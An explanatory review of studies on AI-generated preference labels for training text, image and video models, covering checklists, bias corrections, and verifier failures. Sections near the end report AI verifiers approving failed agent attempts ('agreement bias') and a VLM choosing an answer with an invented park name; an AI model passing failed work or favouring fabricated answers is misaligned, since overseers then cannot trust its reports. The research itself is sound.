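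The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the checklist did best on all of them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. On AlpacaEval, with scores adjusted for length, the checklist improved on the starting model by less than a point. Skywork was far ahead, and ArmoRM and the four fixed qualities also did better than the checklist. Skywork also had a small lead on Arena-Hard, so the claim in the paper's title holds for detailed instructions but not for general conversation.

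The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Without a checklist, the same verifier produced labels that made the generator worse on all five benchmarks. One example from the data suggests why. The prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One answer was correct, and the other was a jumble of several languages. The verifier gave both 100 when it graded each answer as a whole. With a checklist, it gave the correct answer 95 and the jumble 0. The program for that prompt also gave both answers 100, so it did not explain the improvement.

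On FollowBench, the share of prompts for which the generator met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The share was 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% with only the programs, so both parts contributed. The method of writing the lists also mattered, since with direct checklists the share was 72.8% and the IFEval score fell to 74.3, slightly below the starting model's.

Closer agreement with preference labels did not guarantee better training. RewardBench tests how well a method picks the preferred answer from a pair. Skywork was right on 98% of its reasoning questions and the checklist method on 89%. On safety the figures were 93% and 71%, and the researchers say the checklist method shouldn't replace safety training. But training on Skywork's labels lowered the FollowBench score, while training on checklist labels raised it. Skywork also tended to score answers of similar quality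 quite differently. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", it scored two good sentences 33.1 and 8.0, while the verifier with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6.

The paper compares the trained models using automatic benchmarks rather than human raters, and it includes no generator trained on new human labels for the same pairs. It therefore shows that checklists can improve AI labels, but not how those labels compare with human ones. Labeling with 25 grades per condition also took a lot of compute, 92 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Five grades took 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

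### People disagree too

An agreement rate of 70% or 78% can be defended on the grounds that people also disagree with each other. The team that built the summary dataset estimated that human labelers agreed on 73% to 77% of pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore consider their verifier's 78% good in absolute terms.

That comparison favors the verifier because the researchers measured its agreement with human labels only on summary pairs for which the human labeler was highly confident. People probably agree on those pairs more often than on the dataset as a whole.

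But disagreement among people also limits how high a verifier's score can go. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each person finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A rate of 75% implies that $p$ is about 0.85. A perfect verifier would therefore match a single person's label only about 85% of the time. A fairer test would compare the verifier with a majority vote, because under the same assumptions the majority of three people would be right about 94% of the time.

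Often there isn't enough information to make this adjustment. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers leave agreement rates out of their methods sections. Some disagreements are also about taste or values, so there may be no right answer for a majority vote to identify.

The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common way to model noisy labelers, in which a reliability $\kappa$ multiplies the difference between the two outputs' scores. A verifier that likes long answers needs a different model, with an extra term for length:

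$$P_{\text{noisy}} = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[r_1 - r_2]\big), \qquad P_{\text{biased}} = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2 + \lambda\,[\ell_1 - \ell_2]\big)$$

Here $r$ is an output's true score, $\ell$ is its length, and $\lambda$ measures the preference for length. If output 1 is better by one point, a careless person with $\kappa = 0.2$ picks it 55% of the time, so over thousands of pairs the better outputs are still picked more often. If output 1 is also much shorter, so that the length term is −2, the biased verifier picks it only 27% of the time, and collecting more labels from that verifier makes the wrong preference look more certain.

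Running the same verifier again doesn't remove a bias it shows every time. Lee and colleagues sampled several explanations from their verifier and averaged its preferences, and its agreement with human labels fell.

Human labels have biases too. In the Tencent study, people preferred answers with more detail and better style even as the share of acceptable answers fell. If human labelers also favor long answers, their comparisons won't correct the verifier's bias toward them. Asking labelers whether each answer is correct, as that study also did, is more likely to reveal the problem.

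### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

If a project can afford some human labels, they are more useful for correcting the AI labels than for adding to them. People can label some of the same pairs as the AI, and the project can then measure how the labels differ and correct for the difference. If the human labels are only added to the dataset, and there are 20 AI labels for every human one, the AI's biases will still dominate.

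Suppose a verifier picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People and the verifier then both label another 500 pairs, where the verifier picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The verifier's rate is 12 points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 12 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58% for the large set.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss:

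$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} L_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{both}} w_i\,\big[L_i(\hat z_i) - L_i(z_i)\big]$$

$L_i$ is the ordinary DPO loss on pair $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the AI label and $z_i$ is the human one. The first sum covers the $N$ pairs with only AI labels. The second covers the $n$ pairs with both, and estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. A pair contributes nothing to this correction if its two labels agree. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for human-labeled outputs that came from a different generator, and is 1 if they came from the same one.

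The researchers prove that the remaining error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{1/N} + \sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the share of pairs on which the AI and people disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of pairs, 1,000 human labels make the second term as small as 4,000 would if they disagreed on every pair. Developers therefore need fewer human labels when the verifier agrees with people more often. The result depends on assumptions about the generator and the data, and there is additional error when developers have to estimate $w_i$.

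To test the method, the researchers randomly swapped 40% of the labels in a dataset to imitate a poor verifier, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. They trained a small model to write positive movie reviews. Its output was more positive than the starting model's in 83.9% of cases after ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, 93.3% with the correction, and 96.1% with every label correct. The correction also beat ordinary DPO on summaries.

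That is a large gain, but random swaps are an easy test. They make the labels noisy without favoring long answers or any other feature, whereas a real verifier's mistakes follow patterns. In the movie-review experiment, the labels treated as human also came from an AI, GPT-4o-mini.

The correction has a weakness of its own. When people have labeled only a few pairs, the estimate of the AI's bias is itself unreliable, and subtracting it can add more error than it removes. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, deal with this by correcting only part of the bias. At each training step, they calculate three gradients and combine them:

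$$\hat g = f + a\,(h - f) + b\,(F - f)$$

On the pairs with both kinds of label, $h$ is the gradient from the human labels and $f$ is the gradient from the AI labels. $F$ is the gradient from the much larger set with only AI labels. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives the full correction, as in the method above when every weight is 1. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ uses only AI labels.

The bias left in the result is $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is the bias of the AI labels' gradient. If the AI-labeled set is very large, the best value of $a$ is

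$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

$S$ measures the random variation from the human-labeled pairs that the AI labels can't help cancel. Suppose $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 4$. With 100 human labels, the best $a$ is 0.2, and the expected squared error is a fifth of what full correction would give. With 4,000 human labels, the best $a$ is 0.91, and partial correction has little advantage over full correction.

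Nobody knows $B$ or $S$ in advance, so the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training. It moved close to using only AI labels when the verifier was unbiased, and converged to a partial correction when the verifier was biased. Frankel and colleagues report that, when human labels were scarce, this beat earlier ways of combining human and AI labels for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning. Their largest DPO experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. That dataset's labels come from an AI, so the trusted labels in that experiment were presumably not human.

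## Do AI labels match human labels for images and video?

The main studies of images and video suggest that VLM labels can improve a generator about as much as human labels, provided the verifier is asked small, specific questions. Human and AI labels also tend to reward different qualities. The studies come close to Lee and colleagues' head-to-head test for text, but each also changes something besides the labels, such as the outputs in the pairs or the amount of data.

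### Checking text against a picture, claim by claim

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, worked with generators that are themselves VLMs and write about pictures. They wanted to reduce hallucination, in which the text describes things the picture doesn't show. Their method builds preference pairs in five steps:

1. The generator answers the same prompt several times, with identical settings but different random seeds. The answers come from one model, so they have a similar style and differ mainly in content.
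2. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims and leaves out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" turns into "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The verifier, an open VLM, looks at the picture and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". It rejects a claim if "no" is more likely.
5. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen output. Answers with equal counts form no pair, and the method keeps at most two pairs per prompt.

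Here the researchers decompose the output, so each answer has its own list of questions. Because these lists can differ in length, the scoring rule can change which answer wins. If the verifier rejects two of one answer's ten claims and one of another's three, the second answer has fewer errors but the first has a smaller share of errors. The researchers tried both rules and got more accurate pairs by counting errors. Counting favors answers that say little, so they also dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

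They trained each generator with DPO for four rounds, collecting new answers and labels for 4,000 prompts each time. LLaVA 1.5, with 7 billion parameters, learned from the labels of a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B. OmniLMM, with 12 billion, labeled its own answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a hallucination:

| Model | Source of preferences | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | Human check |
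|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | none | 54.5 | 63.5 | 67.1 |
| with RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | none | 19.4 | 36.5 | 52.7 |
| with RLAIF-V | OmniLMM itself | 4.5 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | people | 38.1 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| RLHF-V 13B | people | 12.2 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| Silkie 10B | GPT-4V | 27.1 | 32.3 | 54.1 |

Object HalBench checks for common objects that a description mentions but the picture doesn't show. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written one. The human check is the strongest evidence because no AI model does the grading, and the improvement there is much smaller than on Object HalBench. The human check covers only 146 answers, so LLaVA 1.5's lead over RLHF-V after training is 16 answers. The last three models also started from different generators, so the table can't isolate the effect of the labels.

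After labeling its own answers, OmniLMM hallucinated less than GPT-4V in the human check (35.6% against 45.9%). But when GPT-4 compared the two models' answers for overall helpfulness, OmniLMM won only 28.3% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, using the prompts from RLHF-V's human-labeled data. LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated in 28.5% of answers on Object HalBench after training on the human data, and in 10.1% after training on the new AI-labeled pairs. However, the human data contained answers from other models, with corrections written by people. When Yu and colleagues kept their own method but used the human-written answers as the chosen ones, the rate rose to 25.7%, even though those answers were more accurate. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from pairing two answers generated by the same model. The study doesn't test how well human labels for such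 pairs would have worked.

### How much does splitting help?

The same study compared its labels with those from a simpler method, in which LLaVA-NeXT gave each whole answer a single grade. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs from the study's method, which split answers into claims, and with 66.7% of the pairs from the simpler method.

Both figures are higher than a stricter test would give. A pair counted as agreed if people found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted in the verifier's favor. If people consider a share $t$ of the pairs tied, a verifier that flips a coin will score

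$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

With a third of the pairs tied, that is 66.7%, the same as the result without splitting. The whole-answer grades may therefore have contained almost no information. Consistent with this, training on them barely reduced LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate, from 54.5% of answers to 53.1%. In the same experiment, training on grades made with splitting reduced it to 20.6%. A 96.7% score, by contrast, means that people preferred the rejected answer in only about one pair in 30.

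Agreement with human labels did not fully predict how useful the AI labels were. Training on a set of GPT-4V labels with 92.3% agreement lowered the model's hallucination rate to 37.9%. Training on OmniLMM labels with 90.0% agreement lowered it further, to 33.0%.

These 2024 results are from models that are now several generations old. Current VLMs can probably grade whole answers much better than LLaVA-NeXT could, which would reduce the benefit of splitting them.

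### Over a million labels for pictures

In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) used GPT-4V to label generated pictures. They took 179,000 prompts, mostly from real users, and made four pictures for each with a mix of image generators. GPT-4V graded every picture on prompt-following, aesthetics, harmlessness and fidelity (whether objects have the right shape, such as undistorted hands), and explained each grade. They counted the picture with the higher average grade as better. The resulting dataset, VisionPrefer, has 1.2 million preference choices.

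On two existing datasets of human preferences, GPT-4V picked the same picture as people about 70% of the time. Human labelers agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs in one dataset and 78.1% in the other, so GPT-4V agreed with people roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

The researchers then trained a reward model on VisionPrefer, called VP-Score, and compared it with reward models trained on human labels. The table shows how often each model predicted the human choice in three test sets:

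| Reward model | Labels from | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP-Score | GPT-4V | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| ImageReward | people | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| HPS v2 | people | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| PickScore | people | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |

HPS v2 learned from the HPD v2 dataset and PickScore from Pick-a-Pic, and each did best on the test set from its own source. With those two results excluded, VP-Score, which learned from GPT-4V's labels, came within half a point of the best model on every test set. GPT-4V's labels thus predicted the choices of a new group of people about as well as another group's labels did. People's labels reflect some of the habits of their group, and none of these test sets was labeled by GPT-4V.

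The study also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on each dataset and had people compare the resulting models' images with those from the model before DPO. Across three sets of prompts, the model trained on VisionPrefer won 59.0% to 59.4% of comparisons, compared with 58.2% to 59.4% for Pick-a-Pic, 54.5% to 57.1% for HPD and 53.9% to 55.0% for ImageRewardDB.

This result is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems. VisionPrefer is the largest of the four datasets, with almost nine times as many choices as ImageRewardDB, and its pictures and prompts are different too. The evaluation also used reward models to select the best 3 of 64 pictures per prompt before people saw them, so the win rates partly reflect that selection. The results suggest that a large set of AI labels can compete with a large set of human labels, but they don't show how many AI labels equal one human label.

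The harmlessness grades give the clearest evidence of what the labels captured. Wu and colleagues gave unsafe prompts to generators trained with different reward models and used an automatic detector to count inappropriate pictures. The rate was 4.4% with VP-Score, 21.1% with HPS v2 and 22.3% with PickScore. When they retrained VP-Score without the harmlessness grades, the rate rose to 20.2%. The low rate came from asking GPT-4V about safety, which people may never consider when they simply pick the picture they like.

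### Testing a checklist on long prompts

VisionPrefer combines taste and prompt-following in one average. The Arena-T2I Hard benchmark, which Ban and colleagues released in June 2026, measures only prompt-following. It uses a frozen verifier to answer a DSG-style graph of questions for each prompt.

To choose a verifier, the researchers had a person answer 1,810 questions about pictures made from 100 user prompts. The accuracies of 92% to 93% mentioned earlier come from this test, in which Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than Qwen3.5-27B. The person answered "yes" to 70% of the questions, so a verifier that always answered "yes" would score 70%. When the person answered "no", the two verifiers agreed only 81% to 85% of the time. Because the test relied on one person's answers, we also can't tell how many of the disagreements were that person's mistakes.

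The checklist ranks image generators differently from human voters. Recraft V4 was 29th on Arena's leaderboard of human votes but fourth of the eleven generators in faithfulness on the checklist. HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th on the leaderboard but second to last in faithfulness. Voters probably judge mostly by overall appearance.

A possible weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions, Gemini 3 Flash answers them, and the highest-scoring image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, is also a Google model. To test part of this, the researchers had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, write the questions instead. It wrote about four times as many, and every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09. The order barely changed, but the top two generators swapped places. Gemini 3 Pro Image had led xAI's Grok Imagine by 0.866 to 0.850, and with GPT-5.4's questions it trailed by 0.802 to 0.803. The change is small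 enough to be chance. Gemini 3 Flash still answered the questions in both versions, so the test doesn't rule out a bias in the answers.

### The trade-off between faithfulness and aesthetics

Ban and colleagues also trained generators with online reinforcement learning, using the checklist score directly as the reward and Qwen3.5-27B as the verifier. They did not build preference pairs, so their results show what a generator learns from checklist rewards, but not how well DPO would work on pairs built from the checklist.

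Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the HPSv3 reward model alone made it less faithful, and training it on the checklist alone didn't improve its scores for human taste. But when the researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, another open generator, on HPSv3, its faithfulness score on the benchmark rose slightly, from 0.446 to 0.468.

The researchers then combined the checklist with PickScore. Adding the two raw scores can let one dominate, because a score that varies widely has more influence than one that hardly changes. They therefore put both on the same scale. For each prompt, the generator makes 24 pictures, and the reward signal for a picture is

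$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the picture's score from source $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of that score across the 24 pictures, and $w_k$ is a weight, here 1 for both sources. Suppose a picture's checklist score is 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The checklist contributes +1. If the picture is also one standard deviation below average on PickScore, the two cancel out.

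On FLUX.1-dev, combining the checklist with a reward for taste raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. The checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%, so adding the taste reward didn't reduce faithfulness in this case.

People then compared the combined version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with six alternatives. It won 64.1% of 1,899 votes. Gemini 3 Flash made the same comparisons on a larger set of prompts:

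| Alternative | Human votes for the combination | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageReward | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Trained on four preference-based rewards together | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Trained on its own best pictures, as in DreamSync | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| Trained on PickScore | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Not trained | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The overall figure depends partly on which alternatives the study included. Excluding ImageReward, which clearly damaged the generator, the combination won 60% of votes. Its lead over PickScore, the comparison that isolates what the checklist added, is small. That comparison had 274 votes, so the combination's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 62%.

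Gemini 3 Flash and people picked the same winner in all six rows of the table, but Gemini gave the combination a larger lead than people did in five of them. This could be because Gemini comes from the same family as the model that wrote the training questions, or because its instructions put prompt-following first. Only Gemini evaluated the study's other experiments, so the smaller differences in them deserve some caution.

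One of those experiments removed the dependencies, so the verifier could give credit for the color of a missing object. The resulting generator won 45.8% of comparisons against the full method. Cho and colleagues had found that dependencies barely changed how well a picture's total score matched human ratings, so this result is better evidence that they help in training. Another experiment replaced the tailored questions with 15 general ones, such as whether the key objects are present, and its generator won 46.6% of comparisons.

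Another experiment replaced PickScore with a second checklist of questions about lighting, composition and other visual qualities. This version won 48.3% of comparisons with the original combination, a gap that could be chance with 1,000 prompts, and scoring took about ten times as much computing. It won 60.3% on faithfulness alone, which suggests that favoring the looks PickScore rewards had made the generator's output somewhat less faithful. The 60.3% figure is rough, because the researchers extracted it from Gemini's written explanations with a keyword search that failed on 30% to 40% of them. A checklist can cover visual appeal, but human votes still seem to provide information about taste with less computing.

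### Did the object actually fall?

A reward model for still images can't assess the motion in a video. In *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, Furuta, Zen and colleagues (2024) trained a video generator on short clips of people handling objects. The prompts described actions that video models often got wrong, such as taking a pen out of a box or knocking something off a table.

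The generator made 128 videos for each of 120 training prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro watched each video and either accepted or rejected it, based on whether the action was complete, coherent and physically plausible. A yes/no label is enough to form a pair when one video for a prompt passes and another fails. The researchers compared these labels with four other scores: CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and optical flow, which measures the amount of movement. After DPO, people and two VLMs evaluated videos for the training prompts and 40 new ones:

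| Labels used for DPO | Accepted by people | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 52.7% | 44.5% |
| CLIP | 24.5% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| PickScore | 25.1% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| HPSv2 | 26.0% | 54.7% | 44.9% |
| Optical flow | 26.2% | 54.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini | 34.1% | 56.2% | 46.2% |

Gemini both labeled the training videos and evaluated the results, so the Gemini column is weak evidence. The human column is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. On the new prompts alone, people accepted 28.1% of the videos, up from 18.1%.

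Gemini was also much more lenient than people following the same instructions. It accepted more than half of the untrained generator's videos, while people accepted fewer than one in five. Its labels still improved the generator, presumably because the videos it rejected were worse on average than those it accepted.

HPSv2 and PickScore learned from human choices, so this was partly a comparison of AI and human preferences. The comparison was uneven because those people had judged still images, and a video made of attractive frames can still show a hand that never picks up the pen. Furuta and colleagues did not train a generator on human labels for the same videos. They report a correlation of 0.746 between acceptance by people and by AI, but it compares average results for 12 versions of the generator. It is therefore weak evidence about whether Gemini labeled any one video correctly.

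### Whole videos or one-second segments?

One weakness of human labels for video is that, when comparing two clips, people often prefer the one that is almost still, because video generators make fewer visible mistakes when little is moving. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found in *DenseDPO* that training on such labels improved picture quality but reduced movement. On a set of prompts about human actions, an automatic measure of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6.

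Their remedy is to compare videos with the same motion. They start with a real video $x$ and mix it with two different samples of random noise, $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$:

$$x_0 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon_0, \qquad x_1 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon_1$$

The value of $\eta$, between 0.65 and 0.8, sets how much of the mixture is noise. The generator then removes the noise from each version. Both results keep the original's overall movement but differ in details, such as whether a dancer's arm bends the wrong way.

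Because the two videos match in time, people can also compare them in one-second segments. In over 60% of pairs, each video was better in at least one segment. Suppose one video has a distorted hand in segment two and the other has a flickering face in segment four. A single label for the whole pair would miss one of those faults, while segment labels train the generator to avoid both. A generator trained on 10,000 pairs labeled this way matched one trained on 30,000 ordinary pairs in most respects, and its videos didn't lose motion.

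Shorter segments also made the task manageable for an off-the-shelf VLM. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 frames from both videos and asked which had fewer visual faults. They asked in both orders and recorded a tie if the answers conflicted, which improved accuracy on segments by about 10%. The results, compared with human labels, were:

| Verifier | One-second segments | Whole five-second videos |
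|---|---|---|
| o3, one question per comparison | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| o3, majority vote over segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |

VisionReward, a VLM fine-tuned on a large set of human video preferences, did slightly better than o3 on video segments. On whole videos, o3 did better once it judged each second separately. Breaking up the output made a general-purpose model much more useful as a verifier, as it did when RLAIF-V split responses into claims.

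Next, the researchers trained generators on the different labels. VisionReward scored the results:

| Labels | Text alignment | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| o3, whole videos | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| VisionReward, whole videos | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| o3, segments | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
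| People, segments | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| People, segments, half as many labels | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |

The generator trained on o3's segment labels came close to the one trained on human labels, but it had 5.5 times as many labeled videos. The last row shows that o3's labels for about 55,000 pairs worked better than human labels for 5,000 pairs, but not quite as well as human labels for 10,000. By this measure, one human label was worth between 5 and 11 of o3's. The AI may still be cheaper if its labels cost less than a tenth as much, as Lee and colleagues estimated for text.

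Training on o3's labels for whole videos also reduced motion, even though the videos in each pair had similar movement. So using an AI verifier doesn't necessarily remove the preference for still clips.

An AI model, VisionReward, also graded this comparison, and it learned from human judgments that may include the same preference. But the generator trained on VisionReward's own labels scored lower in all four columns than the one trained on o3's segment labels, which suggests that resembling the evaluator didn't help much. The two generators were also trained with different methods, so Wu and colleagues can't separate the effect of the labels from that of training on segments.

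## Why do verifiers pass outputs that fail?

A verifier can be right most of the time and still pass more bad outputs than good ones. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are good, and the verifier passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It passes 190 good outputs and 240 bad ones. Three quarters of its verdicts are correct, but only about 44% of the outputs it passes are good.

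This happens because bad outputs are so common. If a share $p$ of the outputs is good, and the verifier passes a share $a$ of the good outputs and a share $b$ of the bad ones, the share of good outputs among those that pass is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)\,b}$$

If a better generator produced 60% good outputs, 83% of the outputs that the same verifier passed would be good. With the original generator, passing all 200 good outputs would raise that share only from 44% to 45%. To reach 90%, the verifier would have to pass fewer than 3% of the bad outputs instead of 30%.

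Sampling several candidates per prompt makes it more likely that a bad output passes. If the verifier passes 30% of bad outputs, independently of one another, and all four candidates for a prompt are bad, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.7^4$, or about 76%. A rule that drops prompts with no passing candidate would then keep about three quarters of the prompts it should drop.

Rejections are much more reliable than passes in this example, because only 10 of the 570 rejected outputs are good. Suppose a developer pairs each output that passed with one that failed, and the outputs are independent. Then 44% of the chosen outputs are good, but only about 1% of the pairs are reversed, with a bad output chosen over a good one. In about 55% of the pairs, both outputs are bad.

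Real error rates can be close to these. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) had people label two pictures for each of 398 prompts. A VLM had picked one as the best of 16 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the other was a single sample from a version of the same generator trained with reinforcement learning (RL). A second VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, acted as the verifier. It passed 95.0% of the correct pictures from either source, but it also passed 34.7% of the wrong pictures that the first VLM had picked, compared with 18.8% of the wrong pictures from the RL-trained generator.

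The gap between 34.7% and 18.8% probably comes from selection. A wrong picture that a VLM ranked above 15 others tends to be wrong in a way that VLMs overlook. The chosen output in a preference pair goes through the same kind of selection, so a verifier's accuracy on random outputs can overstate its accuracy on chosen ones.

### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call a verifier's tendency to approve failed work "agreement bias". They studied about 1,300 attempts by AI agents, programs that click and type to carry out tasks, on websites and in desktop software. The verifiers saw the screenshots and actions from each attempt and labeled it a success, a partial success or a failure. Scripts with access to the state of the website or computer supplied the right answers. A smaller experiment used a simulated robot arm.

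The bias appeared in all of the more than 13 model families they tested. The table shows five of the verifiers, before and after a remedy that works in two steps:

| Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, two steps | Failures caught, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
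| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The weakest verifier in Andrade and colleagues' results caught only 34% of failures, although they put the lowest rate at 50%. In one task, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped. The verifier approved the attempt, although the agent had not sorted the results by price or checked out.

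Longer reasoning helped only a little. On the website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 44% of failures when it gave its verdict directly and 47% when it wrote an explanation first. A majority vote over eight such explanations raised that to 48%. Turning on the model's built-in reasoning raised it to 55%, and voting added nothing. The written reasoning often supported the wrong verdict. The researchers also tried more than 28 versions of the instructions, including shuffled criteria and reworded labels, and the bias remained. Removing the "partial success" option made the bias worse, and the model caught only 36% of failures.

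These results also show that a verifier can catch more failures and still be less reliable when it accepts an attempt, if agents succeed less often. The verifier that wrote explanations caught 63% of failures on the desktop and 47% on the web, but agents succeeded at only 22% of the desktop tasks, compared with 47% of the web tasks. By the formula above, about 43% of the desktop attempts it accepted were real successes, compared with about 60% on the web.

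### Describing success first

The remedy is self-grounded verification. In the first step, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt should look like. In the second, it sees the whole attempt along with its own description, and gives a verdict. When the model wrote the description and the verdict in one step instead, it tended to fit the description to the attempt, and the results got worse.

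The largest gains were 25 percentage points in failure detection and 14 in accuracy, both for GPT-4.1 Mini. Most verifiers also accepted fewer real successes, partly because the scripts counted some careless attempts as successful and the stricter verifier didn't. When good outputs are scarce, rejecting more failures is usually worth losing some successes. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates, using two steps instead of one on the invented batch of 1,000 outputs would reduce the number of bad outputs passed from 360 to 192 and the number of good ones from 188 to 176.

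Agents also completed more tasks when the two-step verifier gave them feedback as they worked. On the web tasks, an agent completed 45% without a verifier, 46% with the ordinary verifier and 54% with the two-step one.

This study didn't test judgments of generated pictures, so its exact figures don't carry over to them. An agent often fails by leaving something out over many screens, while a picture shows everything at once. But the test by Ban and colleagues showed that VLMs lean toward "yes" on pictures too. One likely cause is that the verifier knows what the prompt asked for, a problem Tu and colleagues warned about. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a benchmark of common failures in generated pictures, found that for some kinds of failure, a VLM that also saw the original prompt was more likely to say that the picture matched it.

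A checklist already does part of what the two-step method does, because the decomposer writes the conditions before any picture exists. The two-step method may therefore add less than 25 points for pictures. Verifiers given written criteria still miss failures. On the web tasks, a verifier with criteria that researchers had written for the benchmark caught 53% of failures, while one that described success for itself caught 71%.

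The lean toward "yes" also has limits. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) altered questions about pictures so that each question was only partly true. When people answered "no", VLMs usually did too. When people let the false detail pass and answered "yes", VLMs answered "yes" only about half the time.

### Preferring the more informative answer

When the output is text about a picture, a verifier can judge it without using the picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that people had already compared. VLMs chose the better answer in each pair, once with the picture and once without it. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the picture and 65.5% without. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%. On a second benchmark, none of the six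 models gained more than about 4 points from seeing the picture.

The researchers suspected that the models were choosing whichever answer offered more explanation and detail. To test this, they had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture. As verifier, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. The researchers use this 59-point difference to measure informativeness bias.

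People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked it would score 68%, slightly better than GPT-4o did when it could see the picture. When the researchers balanced these pairs against those in which people preferred the less informative answer, the verifiers' accuracy fell to about 55%.

A VLM can choose a false answer even when it reads the picture correctly, so misreading explains only some of these failures. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the picture didn't show. One answer was that the name couldn't be determined, and the other gave an invented name, supposedly carved on a bench. When the VLM was given the question directly, it replied that it couldn't tell the name from the picture, but when it had to compare the two answers, it chose the one with the invented name.

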